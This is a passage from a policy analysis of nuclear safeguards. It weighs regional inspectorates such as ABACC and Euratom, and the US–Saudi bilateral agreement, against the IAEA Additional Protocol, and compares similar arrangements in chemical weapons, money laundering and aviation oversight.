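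The arrangement can cover only matters such as timing, procedures and reporting. It cannot require Brazil to get the IAEA's approval for the submarine or to reveal classified knowledge about it. ABACC is not a party to the arrangement. The agreement leaves the final terms to the IAEA and Brazil on the part of the nuclear programme where Brazil's government has most to protect.

ABACC has nevertheless taken part in the talks. Brazil told the IAEA in December 2021 that it wanted to begin them, and presented a proposal in May 2022. The agency responded that autumn with its own proposal, designed to protect sensitive information. In a report to its Board, the IAEA (2024) described four further meetings with Brazil and ABACC since May 2023. In September 2024, Brazil updated its design information for a land-based prototype reactor, and inspectors tested a procedure for checking the building without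 exposing secrets.

No arrangement had reached the Board by November 2025. Japan's representative noted that Brazil and the IAEA had accelerated their technical discussions and that the agency was regularly checking the design (*Statement by Minister SHIMIZU Chitaru at the IAEA Board of Governors Meeting*, 2025). Australia supported the plan to send any arrangement to the Board, but opposed "parallel processes" that could expose the IAEA's secretariat to political influence (Australian Embassy and Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna, *Naval Nuclear Propulsion*). Australia has a stake in this because it is negotiating similar terms for its future submarines (InDepthNews, 2025).

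There is still time to settle the details, though the prototype reactor will probably need an arrangement before the submarine does. The submarine is now due in 2038, 13 years late, and the navy wants another $194 million a year to build it (Petrov, 2026, *Brazil Nuclear Submarine Delayed to 2038 as Funding Falls Short*).

Argentina has a good reason to watch Brazil's nuclear submarine programme closely, since the submarine would patrol the same ocean as Argentina's navy. But ABACC's Argentine inspectors can check only the places Brazil lets them enter, and Brazil has more reason to keep naval secrets from a neighbour than from almost anyone else.

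### When rivals keep the door shut

North and South Korea had much more reason to inspect each other strictly than Argentina and Brazil did. At the end of 1991 they agreed on a joint declaration that banned nuclear weapons, uranium enrichment and plutonium separation on the peninsula. It took effect in February 1992. Each side was to inspect sites in the other's territory, and a joint commission was to write the rules.

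The inspections never began. The declaration let each country choose which sites to inspect, but the other country had to agree to them. South Korea wanted short-notice inspections, including at military sites. North Korea refused and demanded access to American bases in the South. The commission met repeatedly in 1992 without agreeing on the rules.

Meanwhile, the IAEA started inspecting North Korea in May 1992 under a separate safeguards agreement. Its samples indicated that the country had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. In February 1993 the IAEA asked for a special inspection of two sites it suspected of holding undeclared waste. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

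The Korean case weakens the argument that rivalry makes neighbours strict inspectors, because rivalry can also stop inspections from starting. Neighbours are likely to reach a first inspection only after they have begun to trust each other, and by then they have less reason to be strict.

### What honesty is worth

A simple model shows how much the IAEA loses if a regional inspectorate sometimes withholds its findings. The numbers are illustrative and do not describe Euratom or ABACC.

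Suppose there is a violation at one site. The regional body inspects every site and has a 90% chance of detecting it. If it does, it reports the violation with probability *h*, which stands for its honesty. The IAEA checks a random fifth of the sites and also has a 90% chance of detecting a violation at any site it checks. Its overall chance of finding this one is:

0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18

The violation stays hidden only if the regional body fails to expose it and the IAEA fails too, so the chance of exposure is:

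1 − (1 − 0.9*h*)(1 − 0.18)

The chance is 92% if the regional body is completely honest, 55% if it reports half of what it finds, and 18% if it reports nothing.

Even a small doubt about the regional body's honesty means the IAEA has to check many sites itself. If the target is a 90% chance of exposure, a completely honest regional body can meet it alone, but the IAEA has to check about 53% of the sites if *h* is 0.9 and about 91% if *h* is 0.5.

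Nobody can measure *h* directly, because successful cover-ups go unobserved. The criteria in Article 79(b) are much more useful for judging whether the IAEA's partner can detect a violation than whether it would report one that embarrassed a government. The cases above don't show whether it would, either. In 1968 Euratom had no outside inspectorate to tell, the regional inspectors did not discover Transnuklear's drums, and the IAEA knew about the screens at Resende because Brazil put them in front of the agency's inspectors.

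The formula multiplies the two chances of failure, which is correct only if the failures are independent. This means the IAEA must be just as likely to find a violation that the regional body missed as one that it found. Sharing can break this assumption in two ways.

If both bodies test the same samples, then in the extreme case the IAEA detects a violation at a site it checks only if the regional body has detected it too. Shared equipment can do more damage if a dishonest regional body controls it. Suppose that whenever the regional body decides to hide a violation, it also tampers with the cameras or samples that the IAEA uses, and that the IAEA doesn't notice. The results are:

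| Honesty of the regional body (*h*) | Independent checks | Same samples | Equipment a dishonest partner can spoil |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92% | 90% | 92% |
| 0.5 | 55% | 54% | 46% |
| 0 | 18% | 18% | 0% |

In this model, sharing samples weakens safeguards very little, because the IAEA checks only a fifth of the sites. Sharing equipment does no harm when the partner is honest, but it removes the only remaining protection when the partner is completely dishonest, unless the IAEA can authenticate the cameras and data itself.

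Predictable visits have the same weakness as predictable samples. Suppose the regional body knows which fifth of the sites the IAEA will check, reports everything it finds there, and hides everything it finds elsewhere. It then reports a fifth of its findings overall. If it chose that fifth at random, the chance of exposure would be 33%, but choosing the sites the IAEA will check cuts the chance to 20%. Its reports would also closely match the IAEA's findings, so it would do well on that part of the Article 79(b) test.

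Article 11 of the Protocol to the Quadripartite Agreement requires the IAEA to coordinate even unannounced inspections with ABACC as far as feasible. ABACC could therefore learn in advance where the IAEA is going, and the more it knows, the less the IAEA learns from finding that their results agree.

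## Can a regional or bilateral arrangement replace the Additional Protocol?

Even an honest regional inspectorate can inspect only the places it knows about, and a government that wanted a secret bomb would probably build it somewhere else. The Additional Protocol helps the IAEA look for such places. Brazil and Argentina have never accepted one, and when other countries press them to, they point to ABACC and the Quadripartite Agreement. In 2026 the United States proposed a different substitute for Saudi Arabia, a safeguards agreement between the two countries that would give the IAEA extra access to some Saudi sites but not to the country as a whole.

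### What clean books leave open

Suppose outsiders think there is a 2% chance that a country has a hidden enrichment plant. A regional inspectorate checks every declared site and finds nothing wrong. If a hidden plant would share no material, equipment or staff with the declared sites, those sites would look the same whether or not it existed, so the outsiders' estimate should stay at 2% however good the inspectors are.

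Now suppose the IAEA can also follow up leads anywhere in the country, and that this would give it a 60% chance of finding the plant if there were one. If it looks and finds nothing, the chance that the plant exists falls to:

0.02 × 0.4 / (0.02 × 0.4 + 0.98) ≈ 0.008

That is 0.8%, less than half the original figure. Regional inspectors might notice hints too. An Argentine engineer who has visited Brazilian plants for years might notice that several specialists have moved to jobs they won't discuss. If hints like that gave a 10% chance of exposing the plant, noticing none would lower the original figure only to 1.8%.

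These numbers are invented, and the first case slightly understates what ordinary safeguards can detect. A hidden enrichment plant needs uranium, and if the government took it from declared stocks, the accounts might show a gap. Where accounting is good, a government that cheats therefore has to find a separate supply, most obviously a mine, which the Additional Protocol covers and the Quadripartite Agreement largely does not.

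The IAEA can also ask for a special inspection in Brazil or Argentina if it thinks their information is inadequate. But such a request is close to an accusation, as North Korea's reaction in 1993 showed. Under the Protocol, a visit to clear up an inconsistency is ordinary, so the agency can ask for one while its doubts are still small.

### Why Brazil and Argentina have stayed out

Brazil refuses the Additional Protocol mainly for political reasons. It sees the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a bargain in which countries without nuclear weapons accept inspection and the five nuclear-weapon states disarm. Its 2008 National Defence Strategy ruled out accepting additions to the treaty's restrictions until the nuclear-weapon states had made progress on disarmament. The Protocol is voluntary, so Brazil breaks no rule by refusing it.

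Brazil also argues that it has already done more than most countries. Its constitution allows nuclear activity only for peaceful purposes, and two inspectorates check its material. Brazil also has technology to protect, including the centrifuges at Resende and the submarine programme. The Protocol's provision for managed access would meet part of that concern, but Brazil would still have to declare research and manufacturing that it does not have to declare now.

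Argentina has fewer objections to the Additional Protocol than Brazil, and observers have usually described it as more willing to accept it but reluctant to do so without Brazil. If only Argentina had a Protocol, the IAEA would have rights there that it lacked in Brazil, which would upset the equality on which ABACC is based.

Brazil's two main arguments are hard to reconcile. If ABACC already provided everything the Protocol would, refusing the Protocol would withhold nothing the nuclear-weapon states wanted, and Brazil could hardly use the refusal as leverage for disarmament. The disarmament argument may still be fair, but it concerns what states owe each other and does not help the IAEA find a hidden plant.

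Neither country appears to have changed its position recently. The Arms Control Association (2026), a Washington group that campaigns for stronger arms control, noted in an analysis updated in September 2026 that the United States was still encouraging both to adopt the Protocol. The group counted 144 states, plus Euratom, that had ratified an Additional Protocol.

### What the IAEA concludes

Because Brazil and Argentina have no Additional Protocol, the IAEA's yearly conclusion about them covers only declared nuclear material. ABACC's inspections contribute to that finding but cannot qualify the two countries for the IAEA's broader conclusion. Germany, Spain, Sweden and most of the EU's other members without nuclear weapons have received the broader conclusion for years.

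The Protocol, rather than Euratom, seems to explain the difference. Euratom had been inspecting for more than four decades when the Protocol took effect in the EU in 2004, but the IAEA could draw the broader conclusion for Euratom's members only after the Protocol gave it more information and access. Japan, Canada and Australia also have the broader conclusion, and none of them belongs to a regional inspectorate.

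This comparison is limited because the IAEA made the Protocol a condition of the broader conclusion. A country without one cannot receive that conclusion, whatever is happening on its territory, so the narrower finding for Brazil does not mean that the IAEA suspects anything. Having a Protocol does not guarantee the broader conclusion either, because the agency still has to complete its checks and resolve its questions.

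The condition is reasonable, though, because the declared sites cannot provide the missing evidence. Even Euratom could not have provided it alone, because its powers concern nuclear material and the people who hold it, while the Protocol also covers research and manufacturing that involve no nuclear material. The EU's Protocol therefore divides the work between the Community and the member governments, which must declare some of these activities themselves.

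Brazil and Argentina could give ABACC similar powers, such as letting its inspectors visit any location in either country and take samples there. Each government would then learn much more about the other. But the IAEA must reach its own conclusion, and it could not do that from ABACC's visits alone. It would need the same information and a right to go to the same places. An agreement that provided both would be essentially the same as an Additional Protocol.

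### The suppliers' rule of 2011

A regional arrangement can replace the Protocol under one international rule that would otherwise require it. The rule is part of the export guidelines, not legally binding, of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, 48 states that sell nuclear technology. It covers equipment and technology for enriching uranium or for reprocessing, which separates plutonium from spent fuel. Both processes can make material for bombs.

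In 2004 President George W. Bush proposed that the Nuclear Suppliers Group stop selling enrichment and reprocessing technology to any country that did not already have a working plant. Several governments disliked permanently barring some countries from the technology, so the group turned to a list of conditions for buyers. The United States wanted the list to include the Additional Protocol. But the group decides by consensus, and Argentina and Brazil, both members, could block a rule that shut them out. The members agreed on a text in June 2011.

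Under that text, which the Arms Control Association quotes, suppliers should authorise such exports only if the buyer has a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol in force. Until then ("pending this"), a buyer can qualify by applying "appropriate safeguards agreements in cooperation with the IAEA". These can include a "regional accounting and control arrangement" for nuclear material, provided the IAEA's Board has approved it. The text does not name Brazil or Argentina, but that phrase is very close to the name of the Common System of Accounting and Control that ABACC runs.

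ABACC has presented the rule as recognition that the Quadripartite Agreement is an alternative to the Protocol. In practice it is one, because a supplier can sell to Brazil on the basis of the agreement. But the words "pending this" make the regional arrangement a temporary substitute for a country that has not yet brought the Protocol into force. The drafters set no deadline, which suited both sides. Brazil and Argentina could wait indefinitely, and the United States could maintain that the Protocol was still the standard.

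Jonas, Carlson and Goorevich (2012), in *The NSG decision on sensitive nuclear transfers*, objected to treating the Quadripartite Agreement as equivalent to the Additional Protocol. The Agreement is a comprehensive safeguards agreement with a regional partner, and it lacks the Protocol's wider access. ABACC's website links to their article but quotes only a passage on the "strict model" of joint inspections that Argentina and Brazil follow. The passage is a good answer to anyone who thinks ABACC inspects carelessly, but it does not address the objection, which is about places that neither ABACC nor the IAEA inspects.

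The exception is easier to defend on the grounds that Argentina and Brazil had both mastered enrichment on their own by the 1980s, so refusing to sell them the technology in 2011 would have prevented little. A supplier could also be confident that two inspectorates would inspect any plant it sold them. But this reasoning depends on the history of these two countries, and the rule's wording would also cover any other region that got the Board to approve a similar system.

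The United States had already made the same allowance in its own trade. It concluded nuclear cooperation agreements with Argentina and Brazil soon after the IAEA adopted the Model Additional Protocol in 1997, without requiring either to accept an additional protocol. The Arms Control Association treats these agreements as rare exceptions and notes that the two countries already had their bilateral accounting system. Saudi Arabia has no such system with any of its neighbours.

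### The US–Saudi agreement

American law requires a "123 agreement", named after a section of the Atomic Energy Act, before the United States can conduct major nuclear trade with another country. Talks with Saudi Arabia continued intermittently for more than a decade, stalling partly because the Saudis would not adopt the Additional Protocol or give up enrichment and reprocessing. The Trump administration dropped both demands. On 22 July 2026 the two countries announced a 123 agreement and an accompanying bilateral safeguards agreement. These begin what the U.S. Department of Energy's *United States and Saudi Arabia Reach Historic Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026) describes as a decades-long, multi-billion-dollar partnership.

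Saudi Arabia has little nuclear industry to inspect so far. An Argentine company has built it a research reactor, which has no fuel yet. The government wants two large power reactors and eventually wants to produce its own nuclear fuel. Until 2024 the country had only a reduced form of safeguards, meant for countries with little or no nuclear material, and it agreed to change this only after repeated requests from the IAEA. In 2018 Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman told an American interviewer that if Iran developed a nuclear bomb, Saudi Arabia would follow as soon as possible. The Arms Control Association says there is no evidence that the country has violated the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

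A 2019 law requires the president to justify to Congress any new 123 agreement with a country that has no Additional Protocol. The administration sent its justification for the Saudi agreement in November 2025 and said it would use a bilateral safeguards agreement "in lieu of" the Protocol, according to Arms Control Today's *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal*. It sent the text itself on 24 August 2026.

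The IAEA would inspect Saudi plants under the agreement, although the agreement's name suggests that Americans would. The agency's Board must approve the agreement, which must be in place before any joint nuclear work starts. The IAEA would then have extra rights at "covered sites", the places where the two countries cooperate. Any conversion, enrichment, fuel fabrication or reprocessing under the 123 agreement, and any related research, must take place at a covered site.

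Saudi Arabia would have to give the IAEA a list of these sites within 180 days and update it every year. It would describe each building where joint work happened, including the building's use and contents. It would also report nuclear imports from the United States, the manufacture of related equipment and its fuel-cycle plans for the next ten years. Inspectors could visit a covered site with 24 hours' notice, or two hours' notice if they were already there, and take environmental samples. The notice periods are the same as the Protocol's for nuclear sites, and much of the reporting is similar to what the Protocol requires. The IAEA would decide how often to visit, but would have to keep visits to the minimum needed to meet the agreement's objective.

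The Protocol and the Saudi text differ most when a visit leaves a question open. The IAEA can ask to go elsewhere in the country under the Protocol. Under the Saudi text, the United States and Saudi Arabia agree to consult the agency immediately about how to resolve the matter, but they don't promise access to another place.

| | Additional Protocol | Quadripartite Agreement | US–Saudi safeguards agreement |
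|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors | IAEA | ABACC and IAEA | IAEA |
| Short-notice access within a nuclear site | Any place on the site | Mostly agreed strategic points | Covered sites only |
| Research sites without nuclear material | Yes | No | No |
| Uranium mines and mills | Yes | No routine inspection | Not if Saudi Arabia runs them alone |
| Environmental samples | Any location the IAEA names | Places it inspects | Covered sites |
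| A suspicious place nobody has declared | Access on request | Special inspection | Consultations, or a special inspection under the ordinary agreement |

Saudi Arabia's comprehensive agreement would continue to apply to all its nuclear material, as the last row implies. The bilateral agreement would add safeguards at some sites and remove none.

### Against which baseline?

Arms Control Association's *Nonproliferation Risks of the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026) compares the deal with the Additional Protocol. Its main complaint about verification is that the IAEA would have no right of access to undeclared places to follow up evidence of illicit work. The agency also could not visit a workshop where Saudi engineers were developing centrifuges without using uranium. A uranium mine that Saudi Arabia ran alone would also be outside IAEA oversight, so the agency might not know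 how much ore the country had. These gaps would leave open the route that worries inspectors most, in which a country builds its own centrifuges and feeds them with its own uranium.

The invented figures from earlier show how much this matters. Suppose there is only a 10% chance that a government with a hidden plant would put it at a covered site, and a 60% chance that the IAEA would find it there. The extra access would then have a 6% chance of exposing the plant, and a clean result would lower the estimated probability that one exists from 2% to about 1.9%. The 10% figure is probably too high, since few governments would hide a plant at a site they had just listed for inspectors.

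The Arms Control Association's *Why the U.S. Senate Should Reject the Proposed U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026) further objects that the IAEA could not take environmental samples over wide areas. This is a weaker objection, because even under the Protocol the agency's Board must approve the method before it can be used. The briefing also notes that Trump told the IAEA's members in 2020 that "all countries should adopt the Additional Protocol".

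Richard Nephew, a former American negotiator with Iran, argues in *The Real U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Is Better Than We Thought* (2026) that the terms are better than they first seemed. In July, based on press reports, he thought Congress should probably seek amendments. He still sees problems with the precedent and the possibility of Saudi cheating, but thinks the official text reduces the risk in several ways.

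Most of these concern what the Saudis could get. Before any enrichment, the two countries must complete a two-year study of the proliferation risk and the economics. The study also covers conversion, the step that turns uranium into feed for centrifuges, so Saudi Arabia could not build up a large supply of feed in the meantime. Enrichment could not exceed 5% unless the United States agreed after another study. The agreement also bans the transfer of "restricted data", a legal category that includes sensitive information about how to enrich uranium. If the United States built an enrichment plant in Saudi Arabia, the Saudis could not have access to the technology inside. Nephew thinks the deal effectively gives Washington a veto over Saudi nuclear projects, because it requires American consent throughout.

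These are real restrictions that a Protocol would not provide, since it gives inspectors access but leaves a country free to enrich. They can't replace a Protocol, however, because they don't give inspectors that access. Nephew's argument for the 5% limit assumes that somebody verifies it, which the IAEA could do well at a declared plant but not at a secret one. The administration's assessment for Congress also describes the safeguards agreement as added confidence against the diversion of material, a problem that ordinary safeguards already address.

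Critics doubt the restrictions would last. The Arms Control Association cites a Wall Street Journal report that Saudi Arabia could pursue enrichment alone or with another supplier after ten years if the study came out against an American-built plant. Such a programme would presumably fall outside the bilateral agreement. The details may be in two side letters that the administration has kept confidential, so outsiders cannot confirm this.

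The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, was closer to the defenders' view. On 18 November he called the inspection terms "very satisfactory" even without the Protocol (Murphy 2026, *IAEA chief says planned US-Saudi nuclear deal 'very satisfactory' on inspections*). His opinion deserves weight because his inspectors would do the work. It also makes sense if he was comparing the deal with what the agency has in Saudi Arabia now, because short-notice visits and a list of buildings are better than a comprehensive agreement alone.

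Grossi's statement does not make the deal equivalent to an Additional Protocol, and the IAEA treats the two differently in practice. Unless the agency changes its rules, its yearly finding for Saudi Arabia would cover only declared material, as it does for Brazil and Argentina. Even if the agency were pleased with its access, it could not conclude that the country has no hidden plant.

The value of the deal depends largely on what would happen if it failed. If Saudi Arabia would eventually have accepted the Protocol to get American reactors, the United States has given up a lot. If it would have turned to Russia or China on easier terms, even partial access is a gain. The Arms Control Association doubts that Russia or China would offer easier terms, at least for enrichment. Both are also supposed to follow the suppliers' rule, neither has sold Saudi Arabia this technology so far, and Russia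 prefers to sell fuel for the reactors it builds. On the other hand, more than ten years of American pressure did not get Saudi Arabia to accept the Protocol.

The suppliers' rule could also become an obstacle for the United States. The Arms Control Association argues that selling Saudi Arabia enrichment technology would be an exception to the guidelines, and that other suppliers might then make similar exceptions for countries hostile to the United States. American lawyers might answer that a safeguards agreement applied by the IAEA and approved by its Board is an "appropriate" one "in cooperation with the IAEA". They have some room to argue this, because "including" could introduce either an example or a requirement. But the members wrote the exception for a regional system, and a deal between a supplier and its customer on another continent is plainly not one. The question will matter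 in practice only if the study ends in a decision to transfer the technology.

### Congress

The agreement takes effect unless Congress passes a joint resolution against it during a review period of 90 days of continuous session. The president can veto such a resolution. House Democrats introduced one in September (Zengerle, 2026, *US Democrats look to stop Trump's Saudi nuclear deal*, Reuters). Senators Jeff Merkley and Edward Markey introduced another on 15 October.

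On 1 December the two senators said they expected a vote late that week or early the next. Zengerle's *US senators expect vote soon on bid to block Saudi nuclear pact* (2026) described the resolution as unlikely to pass both chambers. The agreement is expected to come into force later in December, according to *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), an analysis from the Arab Gulf States Institute in Washington.

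The Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, and the new Congress could still make the deal hard to carry out. It could pass a law that allows exports only if Saudi Arabia adopts the Protocol, much as an earlier Congress attached nonproliferation conditions to nuclear trade with China, though the president could veto that too. The White House insists that cooperation will go ahead only if Saudi Arabia joins the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab countries recognised Israel, but the text of the deal contains no such condition.

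### A supplier and a neighbour

Saudi Arabia would be accepting the extra inspections to satisfy a supplier, whereas Brazil and Argentina accepted ABACC to satisfy each other. A supplier worries mainly about what happens to its own goods, so the Saudi agreement covers the sites that involve American cooperation. If a South Korean company built the power reactors without American involvement, they might not be on a covered site. The Quadripartite Agreement covers all nuclear material in Brazil and Argentina, wherever it came from, because a bomb made with home-grown technology is just as dangerous to a neighbour.

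The supplier has much more power to punish than ABACC, which can only inform the two governments. Under American law, the United States can demand its material and equipment back if a customer explodes a nuclear device or violates its IAEA safeguards agreement, and it can stop deliveries long before that. But a serious accusation could cost the supplier's companies contracts worth billions. Its threat to withdraw is most convincing before it has built anything. Twenty years into a 30-year agreement, with American fuel in the reactors and American companies depending on the sales, an administration would have good reasons to give the customer the benefit of the doubt over an ambiguous finding.

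In both Saudi Arabia and Brazil, IAEA inspectors can help correct for a partner's reluctance to look closely. The IAEA has no commercial interest in Saudi Arabia and is not Brazil's neighbor, and its inspectors report to a Board on which many other countries sit. However, they can do this only in places they have a right to enter.

Other countries can also use a supplier's terms more easily in their own bargaining. The United Arab Emirates gave up enrichment and reprocessing and accepted the Protocol. Its agreement with the United States lets it renegotiate if another Middle Eastern country gets a better deal, according to *Merkley, Markey Announce Joint Resolution of Disapproval on U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), from Senator Jeff Merkley's office. The senators also expect Iran to reject any limit on its nuclear programme that Saudi Arabia has escaped. ABACC's exemption has been harder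 to copy, because a country seeking the same terms would first have to persuade a neighbour to exchange inspectors.

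## How other world bodies decide whether to accept someone else's inspection

ABACC's Marco Marzo complained that the IAEA judges how effective a regional system is without publishing the standard it uses. The Chemical Weapons Convention does include a standard. The world bodies for money-laundering controls and air safety also rely on regional inspectors, and one of them goes further than the IAEA ever has.

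### Three conditions for chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect on 29 April 1997, bans chemical weapons and requires members to destroy their stocks and the plants that made them. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, sends inspectors to every declared depot and destruction plant, which is expensive when a country has tens of thousands of tons to destroy.

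Article IV, paragraph 13 of the *Chemical Weapons Convention* covers two countries that already inspect each other's chemical weapons stocks under their own agreement. If the OPCW's Executive Council, a committee of 41 member governments, considers that the agreement meets three conditions, it "shall decide to limit verification" to measures that complement those inspections. Article V, paragraph 16 applies the same rule to former chemical weapons production plants.

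The agreement's verification provisions must be consistent with the Convention's, which the Council can check by comparing the texts. The negotiators had in mind an agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, which would probably have passed this check easily. According to the US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention*, the Convention's detailed rules on verifying destruction came from a draft protocol to that agreement.

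Next, the way the countries carry out the agreement must give "sufficient assurance" that they are complying with the Convention. Even a well-written agreement would fail this test if no inspections had taken place under it. The Convention does not define "sufficient". The Council decides matters of substance by two thirds of all its members, so 14 unconvinced governments could block the reduction.

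The countries must also keep the OPCW fully informed about their verification activities. The text does not specify whether that means measurements and samples or only summaries. Paragraph 14 partly compensates by giving the OPCW a right to monitor how the countries implement their agreement. Under the American analysis's narrow interpretation of this right, the OPCW may check that the inspections follow the Convention's rules but may not supervise the inspectors. On that reading, an OPCW official could watch an American inspector count shells at a Russian depot but couldn't order a recount.

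If the Council finds that an agreement meets all three conditions, it must cut back inspections. Neither nuclear agreement gives a regional inspectorate as firm a claim to reduced IAEA inspection. The IAEA must make "full use" of Euratom's system, but it doesn't have to give up a particular share of its inspections, however good it finds that system to be.

The clause is also narrow in that it does not cover the civilian chemical industry. Countries must still declare all their weapons and plants to the OPCW, and any member can still request a challenge inspection of a site it suspects. As with nuclear safeguards, the partners could take over work at declared sites, but the world body remained responsible for finding undeclared ones.

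Money was supposed to make the arrangement attractive. A country normally pays for the OPCW's verification of its own weapons. If the Council limits that verification, all members share the cost of what remains. Suppose full verification would cost a country $10 million a year, the reduced version costs $3 million, and the country pays a quarter of the OPCW's shared costs. Its bill falls to:

0.25 × $3 million = $0.75 million

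It saves $9.25 million but has to pay its share of the bilateral inspections. If its share is more than $9.25 million, it would be better off with the OPCW.

### The agreement that never took effect

The negotiators added the clause to avoid paying twice for inspections that the United States and Russia were already planning, according to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Senate Executive Report 104-33* (1996). The two countries had by far the largest declared stocks of chemical weapons, about 31,000 tons in the United States and 40,000 in Russia. In an agreement signed in Washington on 1 June 1990, the United States and the Soviet Union had promised to stop production, inspect each other and start destroying their weapons by the end of 1992. Each was to cut its stock to 5,000 tonnes by 2002, according to SIPRI's *The Destruction of Chemical Weapons and Chemical Warfare Agents*.

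Russia inherited the agreement and missed the starting date. GAO's *Arms Control* (1994), a report by the US Congress's audit office, says negotiators settled the verification procedures and the rules for converting old weapons plants to civilian use in March 1993. The Russian government then rejected the deal because it wanted more freedom in converting the plants. An earlier agreement to exchange data and make trial inspections also stalled that year, mainly over the number of inspections. A shortage of money was behind these disputes. Russia expected to spend $5 billion to $6 billion on destroying its weapons and had no comprehensive plan to do so.

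The 1990 agreement never entered into force, as the Jamestown Foundation noted in an account of Russia's missed deadlines. *Chemical Weapons Convention* (Bowman 2002), a briefing for Congress, reports that by 2002 Russia was telling Washington that the agreement had "outlived its usefulness" and that the Convention should replace it. Russia estimated that bilateral inspections would cost more than the OPCW's, so one of the two countries that the Convention's financial incentive was meant for had a financial reason to prefer OPCW inspections. American officials still supported the agreement and continued the talks.

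Ratification might not have been enough anyway. Bowman also reports that American intelligence officials thought Russia's declarations were incomplete, particularly on newer types of agent. The Council would have had trouble finding "sufficient assurance" in an agreement when one party doubted the other's declarations.

The OPCW therefore had to do the full verification itself. By its first summer it was already overseeing destruction in the United States, and by the end of August 1997 it had carried out 66 inspections worldwide, according to the *CBW Conventions Bulletin* (1997). Verification took two thirds of its 1997 budget of about $45 million. The director-general reported in OPCW (1997) that inspectors were continuously monitoring three American destruction plants, and expected more than 120 inspections by the end of the year.

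The US Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2003) counts 340 OPCW visits and inspections at the Defense Department's storage, destruction and former production sites since 1997, and just over 1,050 inspections worldwide. The two counts may not cover exactly the same activities, but they suggest that about a third of the OPCW's trips were to American military sites where Russian inspectors might have done much of the work.

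By 2003 the OPCW had inspected 351 of the 968 commercial sites that made chemicals on the Convention's control lists, according to the GAO. It could probably have visited more of these sites if it had sent fewer inspectors to American and Russian depots, although it also had trouble getting members to pay their contributions on time.

The weapons were still subject to inspection after the failure, because the Convention had its own complete inspection system, which the clause could only reduce. If the negotiators had left American and Russian stocks to the bilateral agreement from the start, nobody would have had the right to inspect them when that agreement stalled. Euratom was a safer partner for the IAEA in this respect, since it had been inspecting for 15 years when the 1973 agreement was signed.

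### Neighbours grading neighbours on money laundering

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body in Paris, sets the world's standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. It evaluates its own members, but most countries belong only to one of nine regional bodies modelled on it, and these bodies evaluate their own members. The West African body, GIABA, is an institution of the regional bloc ECOWAS. It revised its procedures in January for its third round of evaluations (GIABA 2026).

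The evaluators are mostly officials from other member countries. They study the country's laws, spend a couple of weeks there interviewing officials and banks, and grade separately whether it has the rules that FATF requires and whether those rules work. A country might have a good law requiring banks to report suspicious payments but score badly on results because nobody has investigated the reports. The regional body's members then debate the draft evaluation at a plenary meeting and adopt the final version.

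Governments have a reason to be lenient when they evaluate each other for FATF, because each will eventually be evaluated too. A bad report can put a country on FATF's public list of countries with weak controls, which tends to make foreign banks wary of doing business there.

FATF limits this temptation through common rules and outside review. Its *Consolidated Processes and Procedures for Mutual Evaluations and Follow-Up* allows regional bodies some flexibility but requires a set of core elements in every assessment. A new worldwide round of evaluations under the revised procedures began in 2024. Before the plenary, reviewers from outside the evaluation team check that the draft's grades follow from the evidence and match those given elsewhere for similar facts. After adoption, the report goes through a second quality and consistency review, when other countries and assessment bodies can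 object to a serious problem. The regional body delays publication while they resolve it. FATF's own members go through a similar review, so poorer regions aren't singled out. FATF also runs some evaluations jointly with regional bodies, which lets its people see the evidence directly.

Countries that fix the problems can later ask for better grades. In March 2018 the Caribbean body, CFATF, changed its procedures so that quality reviews would cover these new grades for all its members. Upgrades could easily be lenient, because they get less attention than the original evaluation. The change shows that officials thought upgrades needed outside review, but it doesn't show that any had been given too freely.

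There is little direct evidence of how lenient regional evaluations are. A fair test would have two teams grade the same country without seeing each other's results. Joint evaluations don't provide this test, because they produce a single report. Comparing average grades would not settle the question either, since most FATF members are richer and have had longer to build their systems. A regional body could be lenient and still give lower grades than FATF because its members' controls were much worse.

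### Inspectors for hire in aviation

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets minimum safety standards under the Chicago Convention of 1944. Each country must make sure its airlines, aircraft, pilots and airports meet them. This is hard for a small country, because an expert on aircraft maintenance may not be competent to examine air traffic control. If six countries each need a particular specialist for 40 days a year, none can justify a full-time post, but together they need 240 days, about one person's working year.

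Many countries therefore share inspectors through regional safety oversight organisations. ICAO's *RSOOs* describes a platform on which 15 of these organisations and looser cooperative projects exchange experience. ICAO favours the more formal kind in its manual on the subject, because a legal agreement commits members more firmly and makes work easier to delegate.

Regional aviation safety bodies differ in how much authority their members delegate to them. In a loose arrangement, a regional inspector examines an airline and makes a recommendation, and the national authority decides whether to issue the certificate. In a stronger one, the regional body makes that decision itself. Ratajczyk, in a doctoral thesis for Leiden University, cites the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) as an example of a body that exercises some of its members' safety functions with binding legal effect.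 When EASA approves an aircraft design, its members do not each approve it again.

However, the members cannot hand over their responsibility under the Chicago Convention. Only states are parties to it, so ICAO audits states. Its auditors check whether a country has adequate laws, enough qualified inspectors and a working system for fixing safety problems. If a regional body does the inspecting, the auditors can review that body's work, but any shortcoming still counts against the country.

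ICAO's auditors examine a country's system for inspecting aircraft and airlines, and sample its files and practice, but don't repeat the inspections. This is close to what Euratom's members originally wanted from the IAEA. It suits aviation better than nuclear safeguards, because a country that supervises its airlines poorly is usually short of money or staff and has little reason to deceive the auditors. IAEA inspectors have to allow for the possibility that a government is keeping excellent records in order to hide something.

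### Four questions for all five arrangements

| Arrangement | Who sets the standard? | Who sees the raw evidence? | Who can end the reliance? | Who answers for a failure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1973 Euratom agreement | The IAEA, for its own conclusion | Euratom and the IAEA | The IAEA can inspect more, within agreed limits | The state, with the Community as a party |
| Quadripartite Agreement | The IAEA, for its own conclusion | ABACC and the IAEA, often from the same samples | The IAEA can inspect more, within agreed limits | Brazil or Argentina |
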